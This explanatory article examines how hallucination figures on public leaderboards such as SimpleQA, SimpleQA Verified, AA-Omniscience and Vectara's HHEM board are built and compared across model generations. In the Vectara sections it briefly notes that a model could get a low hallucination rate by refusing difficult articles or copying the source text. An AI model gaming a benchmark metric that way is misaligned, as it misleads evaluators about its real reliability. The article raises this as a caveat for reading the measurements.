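# Reading hallucination trends across model generations from public leaderboards

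## What a leaderboard's hallucination trend consists of

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state false things as fluently as true ones. Researchers and developers call this hallucination. Several organizations measure it by giving many models the same test. They publish the results as a ranked table, or leaderboard, and add new models as developers release them. People use these leaderboards to compare model generations, meaning successive releases in one developer's line such as Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to see whether newer models hallucinate less often.

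Newer models appear to invent references less often. Owen Queen of Stanford University and a colleague collected 50 widely cited behaviors of language models from papers published between late 2022 and late 2025, then gave the papers' original prompts to twenty models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviors had almost disappeared in newer models, and the newest models almost never cited works that do not exist, as Vladimir Gubailovsky (2026) reported in a Russian news article, *AI models no longer invent references but flatter more and more*. Every model in the study received the same prompts, which is often not the case on leaderboards. Leaderboard operators may change the questions, instructions or grading between model generations, and the published figure can then move even if the models behave exactly as before.

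### Two meanings of hallucination

"Hallucination" covers two different failures. When a model answers a question from its parametric knowledge, which is what it can recall without documents, search or other tools, a hallucination is a false claim about the world. When it works from a text, such as an article to summarize, a hallucination is a claim that the text does not support. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) puts both into one definition: "false outputs or answers unsubstantiated by evidence".

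Researchers usually distinguish the two as factuality and faithfulness. *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation* (2022) treats faithfulness as the opposite of hallucination and defines it as consistency with the supplied source, while factuality means agreement with world knowledge. Usage has since loosened. According to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026), the definition of hallucination shifted as language models moved from specific tasks to largely open-ended generation, and what a benchmark measures depends on the definition its designers choose.

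An output is often a hallucination under both meanings or under neither. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an article stating that the US Food and Drug Administration approved the first Ebola vaccine in 2019, and a summary claiming that the agency rejected it. The summary contradicts its source and is also false. The two meanings disagree in an example from *The Map of Misbelief* (2025), where the supplied text gives 2001 as the year of Google's founding and the model writes 1998. That year is correct but departs from the text, so a test of summaries would count it as a hallucination and a test of factual knowledge would count it as a correct answer. A model that copied 2001 would receive the opposite mark on each test. A developer could therefore improve a model's score on one kind of test while its score on the other stays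 the same or falls.

Researchers also disagree about whether every false answer is a hallucination. *HalluLens* (2025) separates hallucination from low factuality and criticizes earlier classifications for conflating them. On this view, a model that repeats an error it learned in training has answered falsely without hallucinating. The distinction matters to anyone interested specifically in fabrication, but outsiders can rarely inspect a commercial model's training data, so leaderboard operators normally compare replies with an answer key. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) states that its test checks answers against authoritative sources rather than the model's input or training data. Wrong answers on such a test are a mixture of invented facts, misremembered facts and errors that the model learned accurately from a bad source.

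The main long-running leaderboards come in three kinds. In short factual question sets, of which OpenAI's SimpleQA is the best known, questions have one indisputable answer each, and responses are counted as right, wrong or missing. In summary-faithfulness rankings, chiefly the one from the software company Vectara, models summarize supplied articles and a detector checks whether the articles support the summaries. Knowledge scores such as AA-Omniscience, from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, also use factual questions, but the headline figure subtracts wrong answers from right ones.

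### From a question to a published figure

One question in Jackson and colleagues' paper asks for the higher heating value of coal coke made from bituminous coal, in million Btu per short ton, to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8. Getting from this question to a number on a leaderboard takes several steps, and the leaderboard's operator can change any of them.

An item is a question and its reference answer. An automated agent running on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the original AA-Omniscience items from authoritative sources, then revised or discarded the unclear ones. For instance, it narrowed a question about which case addressed remoteness of damage in contract law by specifying a Privy Council case decided in 2020. The unit and decimal place in the coke question likewise rule out other replies that could pass as right. The choice of items also determines how hard the test is. In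 October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced its 6,000 questions with a set of 3,000, having removed those that no longer separated the models. Most models score lower on the new set, and Artificial Analysis' live results page, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, attributes this to the dataset and not to any decline in the models.

Next, the operator puts the question into a prompt. The prompt in Jackson and colleagues' paper asks for the answer without explanation and tells the model to say clearly if it does not know, because "it is better that you say this than get the wrong answer". This encourages abstention, which is a reply that declines to answer or says the model does not know. Without this instruction, the same model might well guess more often.

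The operator then sends the prompt to a model under particular settings, such as temperature, which controls how much randomness enters the choice of words. Unless the developer recommends another value, Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* sets temperature to 0 for ordinary models and 0.6 for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before replying. Many reasoning models also have an adjustable level of effort. In December 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 held the top three places on Artificial Analysis' board at three effort levels, with net scores of 67, 65 and 64. A gap of three points between two generations could therefore come from the effort level alone. Chance seems to matter less. Each model goes through the question set only once, but Jackson and colleagues found very little variation when they ran a sample of models ten times.

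Suppose the model replies "28.0". A second language model, the grader, reads the question, the reference answer and the reply, and assigns one of four labels. It labels this reply incorrect. It would label "24.8" correct and "25" partially correct, since "25" is accurate but lacks the required detail. If the model replied that it was not certain of the value without checking a source, the grader would label the reply not attempted.

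Grading even such short replies takes some judgment. The grader's instructions in the same paper include two examples that are hard to reconcile. A reply of 100.2 million counts as correct when the reference is 100 million, but a reply of 28.1 million counts as only partially correct when the reference is 28 million. Benchmarks can also grade hedged replies differently. *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), which introduced SimpleQA, marks a reply as incorrect if it names the right footballer and adds, with a disclaimer, that a second player may have scored too. The AA-Omniscience instructions classify a reply as not attempted when it disclaims knowledge of who proposed a thought experiment and then offers two names, one of them right.

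The choice of grader therefore affects the result. Jackson and colleagues chose Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash because its labels agreed with human graders' labels more often than those of the other models they tried. Artificial Analysis now uses OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna. In an August update, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported slightly higher scores on its composite index, which combines several tests, and attributed the rise to more robust grading in the tests it had updated, including AA-Omniscience.

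Finally, the operator adds up the labels for all the items and uses a formula to turn the totals into the published figure. The difference between two generations' figures measures a change in the models only if the items, prompt, settings, grader and formula all stayed the same. A version break is a change to a leaderboard's items, prompt or grader that makes earlier and later scores incomparable. Even without a version break, a later model may have an advantage if its training data includes the questions.

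### The four counts and the scores

Let *c* be the number of correct answers, *p* the number of partially correct ones, *i* the number of incorrect ones, and *a* the number of abstentions. The four add up to the number of questions. SimpleQA has no partial grade, so *p* is zero there. The table applies the usual formulas to an invented model that gets 40 of 100 questions right, 5 partially right and 35 wrong, and abstains on the other 20.

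| Measure | Formula | Invented model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | c / (c + p + i + a) | 40 / 100 = 40% |
| Wrong-answer share | i / (c + p + i + a) | 35 / 100 = 35% |
| Answer rate | (c + p + i) / (c + p + i + a) | 80 / 100 = 80% |
| Correct given attempted | c / (c + p + i) | 40 / 80 = 50% |
| Hallucination rate (AA-Omniscience) | i / (p + i + a) | 35 / 60 = 58% |
| Net score | 100 (c − i) / (c + p + i + a) | 100 × 5 / 100 = 5 |

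Wei and colleagues combine accuracy and correct-given-attempted into an F-score, their harmonic mean. For the invented model this is 2 × 0.40 × 0.50 / (0.40 + 0.50), or about 44 percent. They also describe a more general way of scoring, in which a correct answer earns one point, an abstention earns nothing and a wrong answer loses a fixed *k* points. The average score per question is then (c − k·i) / (c + p + i + a). Jackson and colleagues set *k* to 1 and multiplied the average by 100 to get the net score, which they first called the Omniscience Index. It runs from −100 to 100 and is zero when there are as many right answers as wrong ones.

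The size of the penalty determines when a guess is worthwhile. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, a guess with probability *q* of being right adds *q* − *k*(1 − *q*) points on average, which is positive only if *q* is greater than *k* / (1 + *k*). With no penalty, as in plain accuracy, any guess with some chance of success raises the expected score. At a penalty of 1 the model needs to be more than 50 percent sure, and at a penalty of 9 more than 90 percent sure. Per 100 questions, the same replies from the invented model score 40 with no penalty, 22.5 with a penalty of one half (a milder version that Jackson and colleagues suggest for the future), 5 with a penalty of 1 and −275 with a penalty of 9. Choosing a penalty means judging how much harm a wrong answer does compared with the good of a right one, and that differs between a pub quiz and a hospital.

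AA-Omniscience's hallucination rate is the easiest of these figures to misread. The invented model's 58 percent means that it answered 35 of the 60 questions it failed to get fully right wrongly, instead of abstaining or giving a partial answer, not that 58 percent of all its answers are false. *Independent AI Testing Authority Turns from Saturated Knowledge Benchmarks*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes the measure as incorrect answers divided by total answers, and cites an accuracy of 54 percent and a hallucination rate of 88 percent for Gemini 3 Pro Preview. These two figures cannot have the same denominator, because a model that gets 54 questions in 100 right can get at most 46 wrong. Under the correct formula, the model gets 88 percent of those 46 wrong, or about 40 per 100 questions, and 54 minus 40 matches the article's net score of 13 to within rounding.

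Vectara also reports a hallucination rate but calculates it differently. Its detector scores each summary between 0 and 1, and a score below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. The hallucination rate is the share of a model's summaries that score below 0.5. Refusals are left out of this rate and reported through a separate answer rate. If a model summarizes 95 of 100 articles and 19 of those summaries score below 0.5, its hallucination rate is 20 percent and its answer rate is 95 percent. A summary with one unsupported claim counts the same as a summary with five. A 20 percent rate from Vectara can't be compared directly with a 58 percent rate from AA-Omniscience.

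Two formulas can produce opposite trends on the same leaderboard, even when nothing else changes. Suppose the invented model has a successor that gets 60 of the same 100 questions right, 5 partially right and 30 wrong, and abstains on 5. The wrong-answer share falls from 35 to 30 percent and the net score rises from 5 to 30, but the hallucination rate climbs from 58 to 75 percent, because the successor gives wrong answers to 30 of the 40 questions it doesn't get right. Someone who puts all 100 questions to both models will still receive fewer false answers from the successor. The hallucination rate is useful for learning what a model does when it lacks the answer, but the two rates describe behavior on different sets of questions, and the 40 that the successor missed are probably harder, on average, than the 60 that its predecessor missed.

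## Short factual questions: SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified

OpenAI released SimpleQA in October 2024. By then, leading models scored so high on older question sets such as TriviaQA that those sets could no longer separate them. SimpleQA has 4,326 questions, such as "Who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010?" (Michio Sugeno). In September 2025, researchers at Google published SimpleQA Verified, a corrected selection of 1,000 of these questions. Both sets test parametric knowledge, so models normally answer them without search.

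### How OpenAI built SimpleQA

OpenAI hired people to write questions from web pages, under rules meant to leave each question with one defensible answer. For example, a question about where Barack and Michelle Obama met had to ask for the city or the company, because "Chicago" and the name of a law firm would both be right answers to "where". Answers also had to stay the same over time, so a question about a character's partner in a television series had to specify the season.

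The questions also had to be hard. Wei and colleagues showed each writer four replies from OpenAI models, and the writer could keep a question only if at least one reply was wrong. For most of the work, all four replies came from versions of GPT-4. Toward the end, the team replaced one of those versions with GPT-3.5 to make the questions slightly easier and give smaller models a chance of answering some correctly.

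A second person then answered every question without seeing the first answer, and OpenAI dropped the questions on which the two disagreed. A third person answered a random 1,000 of the remaining questions and matched the reference answer 94.4 percent of the time. Wei and colleagues reviewed the 56 mismatches by hand. The automatic grader had misjudged 15 good answers, and the third person had made 13 mistakes. The other 28 came from faults in the data, such as a question that asked for the year an exhibition showed John Lennon's psychedelic Rolls-Royce, when it had shown the car in two different years. The team therefore estimated that about 3 percent of SimpleQA is faulty. The true figure could be higher, because the check would miss an error that all three people copied from the same page. Wikipedia is a source for about 3,500 of the questions.

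A ChatGPT model grades each reply as correct, incorrect or not attempted. Wei and colleagues read 300 graded replies and disagreed with two of the grades. They acknowledge that their headline figure, the F-score, rewards some guessing, because a model that is more than 50 percent sure of an answer always gains by giving it. The threshold is lower than that, because under their formula a guess raises the expected F-score whenever its chance of being right exceeds half the model's current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40 percent gains from any guess that is more than 20 percent likely to be right.

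### The launch results

These figures are for four OpenAI models at launch. All except the F-score are percentages of all questions. GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini answer directly, while o1-preview and o1-mini were early reasoning models.

| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | F-score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 1.0 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 0.9 | 8.6 |
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 9.2 | 44.8 |
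| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 28.5 | 9.4 |

The two small models answered about equally few questions correctly, but o1-mini gave 27 fewer wrong answers per 100 questions because it declined to answer more than a quarter of them. The F-scores barely reflect this difference, at 9.4 for o1-mini and 8.6 for the other model. OpenAI suggested that the reasoning models might be using their extra thinking to recognize when they did not know an answer.

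*The Missing "I Don't Know"* (2026) shows that the eight models from the launch rank differently by net score than by accuracy. With a penalty of one point per wrong answer, GPT-4o drops from second to sixth, below Claude 3 Haiku, which got only 5.1 percent of the questions right but abstained on 75.3 percent. With a penalty of two points, Claude 3 Sonnet, which abstained almost as often as Haiku, comes first and o1-preview falls to fifth.

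GPT-4o almost never abstained, even though it had some signal that it might be wrong. Wei and colleagues asked each model the same questions 100 times and found that the answers it repeated more often were more likely to be correct. For o1-preview, an answer's frequency roughly matched its chance of being correct. The confidence that models stated as a percentage also rose with accuracy, but it was consistently too high.

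### What Google changed

*SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) identified several faults in the original set. Some reference answers were wrong or disputed. Too many questions were about science and technology, and a third of all answers were dates. Many questions were near copies of each other, apparently because individual writers reused a formula that worked. For example, 119 questions ask when various Colombian municipalities were founded. A model that didn't know these dates would lose almost three points on those questions alone.

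The team cut the set down in stages and tracked the F-score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at each one.

| Step | Questions left | Gemini 2.5 Pro F-score |
|---|---|---|
| Original SimpleQA | 4,326 | 55.1 |
| Keep one question per source page | 3,095 | 54.3 |
| Remove questions with similar meaning | 2,871 | 54.4 |
| Remove questions with similar wording | 2,664 | 54.4 |
| Remove sources whose publishers restrict AI crawling | 1,855 | 55.0 |
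| Balance topics and answer types | 1,218 | 54.0 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, non-numeric answers | 1,117 | 56.1 |
| Resolve conflicting sources, numeric answers | 1,073 | 56.5 |
| Add acceptable ranges to numeric answers | 1,073 | 58.4 |
| Remove the easiest remaining questions | 1,000 | 55.6 |

Only 145 of the 3,326 discarded questions were removed because their sources conflicted. Most of the others were removed because they were repetitive, made the set unbalanced or came from publishers who had opted out, so the small size of the new set doesn't show how many errors the old one contained.

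The second-to-last stage changed which answers count as correct, without removing any questions. The original grader required numbers to be correct to the last significant figure and marked a reply of 8,333 UN Volunteers as incorrect because the reference was 8,282. Haas and colleagues added a range to the reference, from 8,199 to 8,365, which made the same reply correct. Such changes raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score by 1.9 points. The final stage lowered it by 2.8 points by discarding 73 questions that leading models could already answer.

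Haas and colleagues also rewrote the grading instructions for hedged replies. To find the difficult cases, they graded each reply ten times and read those whose grades varied. A reply that offers three possible pairs of names for Barack Obama's children without settling on one counts as incorrect under OpenAI's instructions but as not attempted under Google's. A model that often lists several candidates without choosing one will therefore have a lower share of wrong answers on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA, even if its replies are identical. The new instructions also tell the grader to ignore extra detail around the direct answer unless it contradicts the reference.

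### Successive models under one setup

Gemini 2.5 Pro led SimpleQA Verified at the benchmark's launch, with an F-score of 55.6. Haas and colleagues ran thirteen models through the developers' APIs with standard settings and no tools, and graded them all with GPT-4.1. Only the model varied, so their results can be used to compare successive OpenAI models without version breaks. The wrong-answer shares below are the answer rate minus accuracy.

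| Model | F-score | Accuracy (%) | Wrong-answer share (%) | Abstentions (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 34.9 | 34.4 | 62.6 | 3.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 39.9 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 |
| o3 | 51.9 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 |
| GPT-5 | 52.3 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 |
| o4-mini | 23.4 | 23.0 | 73.5 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 24.6 | 17.3 | 23.1 | 59.6 |

Among the larger models, wrong answers fell from about 63 per 100 questions with GPT-4o to 44 with GPT-5, mainly because GPT-5 answered more questions correctly. When GPT-4o did not get a question right, it gave a wrong answer 95 percent of the time and abstained otherwise. The figure was 99 percent for o3 and still 89 percent for GPT-5.

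The small models changed differently. GPT-5 Mini answered fewer questions correctly than o4-mini, but its share of wrong answers was 50 points lower because it abstained on most of the set. This is by far the largest change in behavior in the table, yet the two models' headline F-scores differ by about one point.

### Questions chosen because older models failed them

Questions in both sets were selected partly because particular models got them wrong, so low scores are easy to misread. The news site The Decoder (2024) had to correct its article on SimpleQA's launch after a journalist took the low scores as a measure of the models' overall abilities. GPT-4o's 38 percent accuracy on questions picked to trip up GPT-4 does not show how often it is right about ordinary facts.

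Selection also distorts comparisons between generations. Suppose two models each answer 80 of the same 100 questions correctly, and their errors are unrelated. If a test includes only the 20 questions that the first model missed, the first model scores zero and the second scores about 80 percent. The second would look like a large advance, although both models did equally well on the full set.

The real effect is much milder. OpenAI kept a question if at least one of four replies was wrong, and GPT-4o still got more than a third of SimpleQA right. Google then added a second round of selection. When Haas and colleagues chose among similar questions, they preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all answered wrongly. They also used these three models to balance the topics and, at the end, to discard easy questions.

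They also ran every model on the full original set with the same grader, so the effect of this second round can be roughly estimated. On the original set, GPT-5's F-score was 50.5 and GPT-4o's was 38.4, a gap of 12.1 points. On SimpleQA Verified the gap is 17.4, so about five points of GPT-5's apparent lead come from the change of questions. Selection may not explain all five, since removing faulty questions may also help the stronger model more. But GPT-4o was one of the three models used for filtering, and its score fell by 3.5 points while GPT-5's rose by 1.8. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, the successors to another of the three, lost 4.0 and 4.4 points, perhaps because models from the same developer tend to have similar gaps in knowledge.

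The gap of 12.1 points is probably too large as well, since OpenAI had already selected the original questions against GPT-4 models. Wei and colleagues looked for signs that SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models and were somewhat reassured that Anthropic's also scored low. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got fewer questions right than GPT-4o, but it abstained on 35 percent of them and answered 44.5 percent of the rest correctly, against about 39 percent for GPT-4o. Claude may have skipped the hardest questions, so the comparison does not settle whether SimpleQA was hard only for OpenAI's models.

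Comparisons between two models released after the questions were selected are safer, because neither model's failures were used to choose them. A model may still inherit gaps from a predecessor whose failures were used. Selection most inflates the steepest part of a SimpleQA trend line, which runs from GPT-4o to the models of 2025.

### Scores in 2026 and the approach to the ceiling

Gemini 3 Pro scored 72.1 percent on SimpleQA Verified in November 2025, according to Google's *A new era of intelligence with Gemini 3*. This is more than 16 points above the launch result for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Google reported both figures. The gain is too large to be due to chance. Guessing more often can't explain it either, because Gemini 2.5 Pro had abstained on only 1.1 percent of the questions.

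For later models, the most useful source is the research group Epoch AI, which runs the set itself and reports plain accuracy instead of an F-score. In late 2026, Epoch AI's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* listed that model at 74 percent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at 47 percent. Both models were released in February. The best model on the board had reached 94 percent. Epoch AI listed no score for Gemini 3 Pro, so comparing it with Gemini 3.1 Pro requires figures from two organizations. The difference of about two points is too small to interpret. With 1,000 questions, chance in the selection of questions gives each score a standard error of about 1.4 points, and any difference in setup would add to the uncertainty.

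Epoch AI also changed the test behind its current scores. *SimpleQA Verified* explains that on August 27, 2026, Epoch AI began telling models that "this is a guessing game, not a test" and that a wrong answer carries no penalty. It retired the scores measured without this instruction. Among the models it ran again, abstentions fell from an average of 15 percent of questions to under 1 percent. The new scores are a cleaner measure of factual recall, but they no longer show whether a model would abstain without the instruction. Because the prompt encourages guessing, nearly every question that a model does not get right is now a wrong answer.

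Claude's scores show how misleading a series can be across such a break. Claude Opus 4 had an accuracy of 19.2 percent in Haas and colleagues' results, and Epoch AI reports 47 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Accuracy more than doubled, but the models' knowledge may have grown less, because Opus 4 abstained on 64.5 percent of the questions. If it had guessed on all of those and got a quarter of them right, its accuracy would have been about 35 percent, and more than half of the apparent gain would disappear.

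Scores collected from different sources are even less reliable for showing a trend. LLM Stats, a website that gathers benchmark results, ranks 44 models on the original SimpleQA using only scores reported by their developers. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp leads with 97.1 percent. In Haas and colleagues' figures, an earlier DeepSeek model, R1, scored about 32 on the same questions without tools. They found that models with tools score almost perfectly on SimpleQA Verified, so the 97.1 percent probably reflects access to search.

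A best score of 94 percent leaves little room for the next generation to improve. The leading model misses about 60 questions. If SimpleQA's original error rate of 3 percent still applied, about half of those misses would be due to errors in the test. Google's corrections have probably reduced that number, but any remaining errors make up a larger share of the misses as scores rise. A later model that scores 96 percent might know more, or it might have had better luck with the grader or seen leaked questions in training.

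Saturation, the point at which the best models score too close to the maximum for a test to separate them, also makes fabrication harder to measure. A test can show what a model does when it doesn't know an answer only if it includes enough questions the model can't answer. Suppose a future operator removed Epoch AI's instruction to guess, and a model abstained on half of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly. The margin of error on that 50% rate would be about 13 percentage points in either direction, so even a substantial change in the next generation could go unnoticed. Smaller models miss far more questions, so they would still give a usable measurement.

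A high score on this set would also leave most of a model's factual claims untested. SimpleQA covers questions with one short, stable answer that the question writers could find on the web by the end of 2023. Wei and colleagues leave open whether doing well on such questions carries over to long replies containing many facts. Google DeepMind's *Evals* still lists SimpleQA Verified, alongside a newer suite, FACTS, which separately tests parametric knowledge, search, images and supplied documents. Harder questions would separate the leading models again, but their scores could not be added to the SimpleQA series.

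## Faithfulness in summaries: the Vectara leaderboard

Vectara gives a model an article to summarize and checks whether the article supports the summary, whereas SimpleQA tests a model on questions without any source text. Vectara sells software that answers questions from a business's own documents. It started its leaderboard in November 2023 and had tested more than 130 models by 2025.

### How a summary gets its score

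A detector called HHEM (Hughes Hallucination Evaluation Model) checks the summaries. It is named after Simon Mark Hughes, who led the development of the first version, and it is far smaller than most of the models it scores. The OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* describes it as a Microsoft language model, DeBERTa-v3-base, that was trained further, first to judge whether one statement follows from another and then on summaries.

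HHEM scores each pair of article and summary from 0 to 1. Vectara counts a summary that scores below 0.5 as a hallucination and leaves refusals out of the hallucination rate.

Vectara's *HHEM 2.1*, which announced a new version of the detector, includes an example whose source is a short passage that describes the plot of the film *Boyhood* and names some actors. The summary adds that Richard Linklater directed the film and wrote it with Vanessa Taylor. The passage mentions neither person, and HHEM-2.1 scores the summary 0.26. Linklater did direct *Boyhood*, so part of the unsupported sentence is true.

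The leaderboard measures only whether a model's summary keeps to a given article. It doesn't measure whether a model recognizes what it doesn't know, because the article contains everything the summary needs. A model that invents dates it can't recall may still copy dates accurately from an article. Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) nevertheless calls summarization "a good analogue to determine how truthful the models are overall". Its practical reasons for testing summaries are better. Outsiders don't know what data a model learned from, but they can check a summary against its article. Many products also ask a model to summarize search results. Neither reason shows that a model faithful to an article is also truthful without one, and some models rank very differently on knowledge tests.

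One way a model can get a low hallucination rate without summarizing well is to refuse difficult articles. Vectara originally calculated every model's rate on the 831 articles, out of 1,000, that all the models had summarized. It now uses whichever articles each model summarized, so a selective model could gain an advantage. For this reason, Vectara publishes each model's answer rate, and its chart of the 25 best models at the 2025 relaunch left out any model that answered less than 95 percent of the time.

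Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) acknowledge in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* that a model could also avoid hallucinations by repeating some or all of the article. The team, most of whom worked at Vectara, treats summary quality as a separate matter, and the leaderboard doesn't score it.

### The same summaries under two detectors

The original articles came from sources such as CNN, the Daily Mail, BBC News and Wikipedia. Their median length was about 217 words, but a quarter had more than 424. The first detector, HHEM-1.0, could process at most 512 tokens (word fragments), or roughly 400 English words, so at least a quarter of the articles were too long for it to process in full with their summaries. It also missed some plain errors, and gave the *Boyhood* summary a score of 0.98.

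The table compares the rates in the first edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard* (2023) with those in the April 2025 edition. Vectara switched the leaderboard to HHEM-2.1 in 2024.

| Model | HHEM-1.0 (%) | HHEM-2.1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3.5 | 1.9 |
| Llama 2 70B | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 5.9 | 10.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 5.6 | 11.3 |
| Claude 2 | 8.5 | 17.4 |

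The models' behavior almost certainly did not change. For GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 2 7B, the average summary length is the same in both editions to a tenth of a word, so Vectara appears to have rescored its stored summaries. With the new detector, GPT-4's hallucination rate fell by more than a third and Claude 2's doubled.

### Model generations on the original articles

Rates from the HHEM-2.1 period are safer to compare with each other. In the August 2025 edition of Vectara's *Hallucination Leaderboard*, the rate for Anthropic's Sonnet models fell sharply once, from 16.3 percent for Claude 3 Sonnet to 4.6 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and then barely changed, at 4.4 and 4.5 percent for the next two generations. The rate for Google's Pro models fell from 9.1 percent for the first Gemini 1.5 Pro to 0.8 percent for Gemini 2.0 Pro, but a June 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro was at 2.6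 percent.

OpenAI's models had little room to improve, since GPT-3.5 Turbo, the oldest of them, had a hallucination rate of only 1.9 percent. GPT-5 at high reasoning effort had a rate of 1.4 percent. On 831 articles, those rates amount to about 16 and 12 flagged summaries, a difference that could easily be chance. OpenAI's o3, released between those two models, had a much higher rate of 6.8 percent.

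Vectara said it replaced the benchmark because of this crowding at the top and because short news articles did not test abilities that models had since gained, such as reading very long documents.

### The rebuild of November 2025

The new set has 7,731 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine, finance, sport and technology. Vectara classed 3,792 of them as low in complexity and 3,939 as high. It gives a news article about panic attacks as an example of an easy text, and a page from a chip manual explaining which pins determine how a device starts up as an example of a hard one. Vectara had published the summaries of the original articles, but it keeps the new articles private so that developers can't tune their models to them, which also means outsiders can't check the results.

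The prompt changed as well. The old one told the model it was a chatbot answering questions from data and asked for a concise summary of the core information. The new one forbids the model from making inferences or using internal knowledge, and limits the summary to 20 percent of the article's length. It also gives the model a sentence to use if the text is unreadable or insufficient.

Rates were much higher on the new set. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and inexpensive model, had the lowest at 3.3 percent. Google's newly released Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 13.6 percent and missed the top 25. GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Grok 4, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b were all above 10 percent. The order also changed, with GPT-5 no longer ahead of Flash-Lite as it had been on the old articles. Because the articles and the prompt changed together, the old and new rates don't form one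 series.

Vectara found that complex articles consistently produced higher hallucination rates than simple ones. It also sorted the articles into ten groups by length and found that rates generally rose as articles got longer. Part of that rise may come from the scoring, because a longer article permits a longer summary, and one unsupported claim can be enough to fail it. If each claim has a 1 in 200 chance of being unsupported, a summary with 10 claims has about a 5 percent chance of containing at least one error, and a summary with 100 claims has about a 39 percent chance. A model generation that writes longer summaries than its predecessor could therefore get a worse rate without making more errors per sentence.

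### Reasoning models and the 2026 results

The high rates of several reasoning models led some people to conclude that reasoning itself causes hallucination. CodingFleet (2026), a company that offers access to many models, calls this a "reasoning tax" and suggests that long chains of reasoning drift from the source. It cites DeepSeek V3.2 at 5.3 percent against DeepSeek-R1 at 11.3 percent, and Grok 3 at 5.8 percent against a reasoning version of Grok 4 Fast at 20.2 percent. But each pair consists of two different models, so reasoning isn't the only difference between them.

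Vectara ran some models at more than one setting on its original articles, which allows a cleaner comparison. In the August 2025 results, more reasoning lowered GPT-5's hallucination rate from 4.9 percent at minimal effort to 1.4 percent at high effort. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rate barely changed, at 4.4 percent without extended thinking and 4.5 percent with it. Reasoning might still raise the rate on longer documents, but the pairs that CodingFleet cites can't establish that.

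CodingFleet also copied rates for some models from Vectara's board in May 2026. Vectara had not yet added Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic had recently released.

| Model | Hallucination rate (%) |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 5.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.6 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 9.3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10.6 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 10.8 |
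| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12.0 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro's rate is 3.2 points below Gemini 3 Pro's. With more than 7,700 articles, chance would rarely produce a gap of more than about one point, so this is probably a real improvement if the detector stayed the same. GPT-5.5's rate is also below GPT-5's, which is known here only as above 10 percent. DeepSeek's rate rose from 5.3 percent with V3.2 to 8.6 percent with V4 Pro. Small models continue to do well, and GPT-5.4 Mini's rate is less than half Claude Opus 4.7's.

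### How often HHEM is wrong

Vectara calculates its hallucination rates from HHEM's verdicts, so HHEM's errors affect the rates. Tamber and colleagues measured those errors on four sets of summaries that people had already labeled. They used balanced accuracy, the average of the share of hallucinated summaries that a detector catches and the share of faithful summaries that it passes. Random guessing gives 50 percent.

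HHEM-2.1-Open, the public version of the detector, averaged 65.8 percent across the four sets when it was run on whole summaries. HHEM-1.0 averaged 59.8 percent. The best detector in the comparison, GPT-4o prompted to reason through each case, averaged 77.4 percent.

Both versions of HHEM did best on AggreFact, a set of summaries by models older than ChatGPT. HHEM-1.0 scored 78.9 percent there, but between 50 and 57 percent on the three sets written by newer models. HHEM-2.1-Open scored 76.6 percent on AggreFact and between 52 and 70 percent on the others. The sets differ in other ways too, but Tamber and colleagues suggest that newer models may make subtler errors.

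This could create a false trend. If *t* is the true share of hallucinated summaries, *s* the share of those that the detector catches and *f* the share of faithful summaries that it flags by mistake, the published rate is

*s* × *t* + *f* × (1 − *t*).

Suppose a model hallucinates in 10 percent of its summaries, and the detector catches 40 percent of these and wrongly flags 0.5 percent of the rest. The published rate is about 4.5 percent. Now suppose the model's successor also hallucinates in 10 percent of its summaries, but its errors are subtler, so the detector catches only 20 percent of them. The published rate falls by almost half, to about 2.5 percent, even though both models hallucinate equally often.

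FaithBench was the hardest of the four sets for HHEM. Vectara and outside researchers built it from Vectara's own leaderboard, choosing 75 articles for which several detectors, including HHEM, had often disagreed about the summaries. Human annotators then labeled ten models' summaries of each article. They called a hallucination "unwanted" if it contradicted the article or lacked support, and "benign" if it was absent from the article but supported by world knowledge, such as the fact that Linklater directed *Boyhood*. They could also label a case "questionable".

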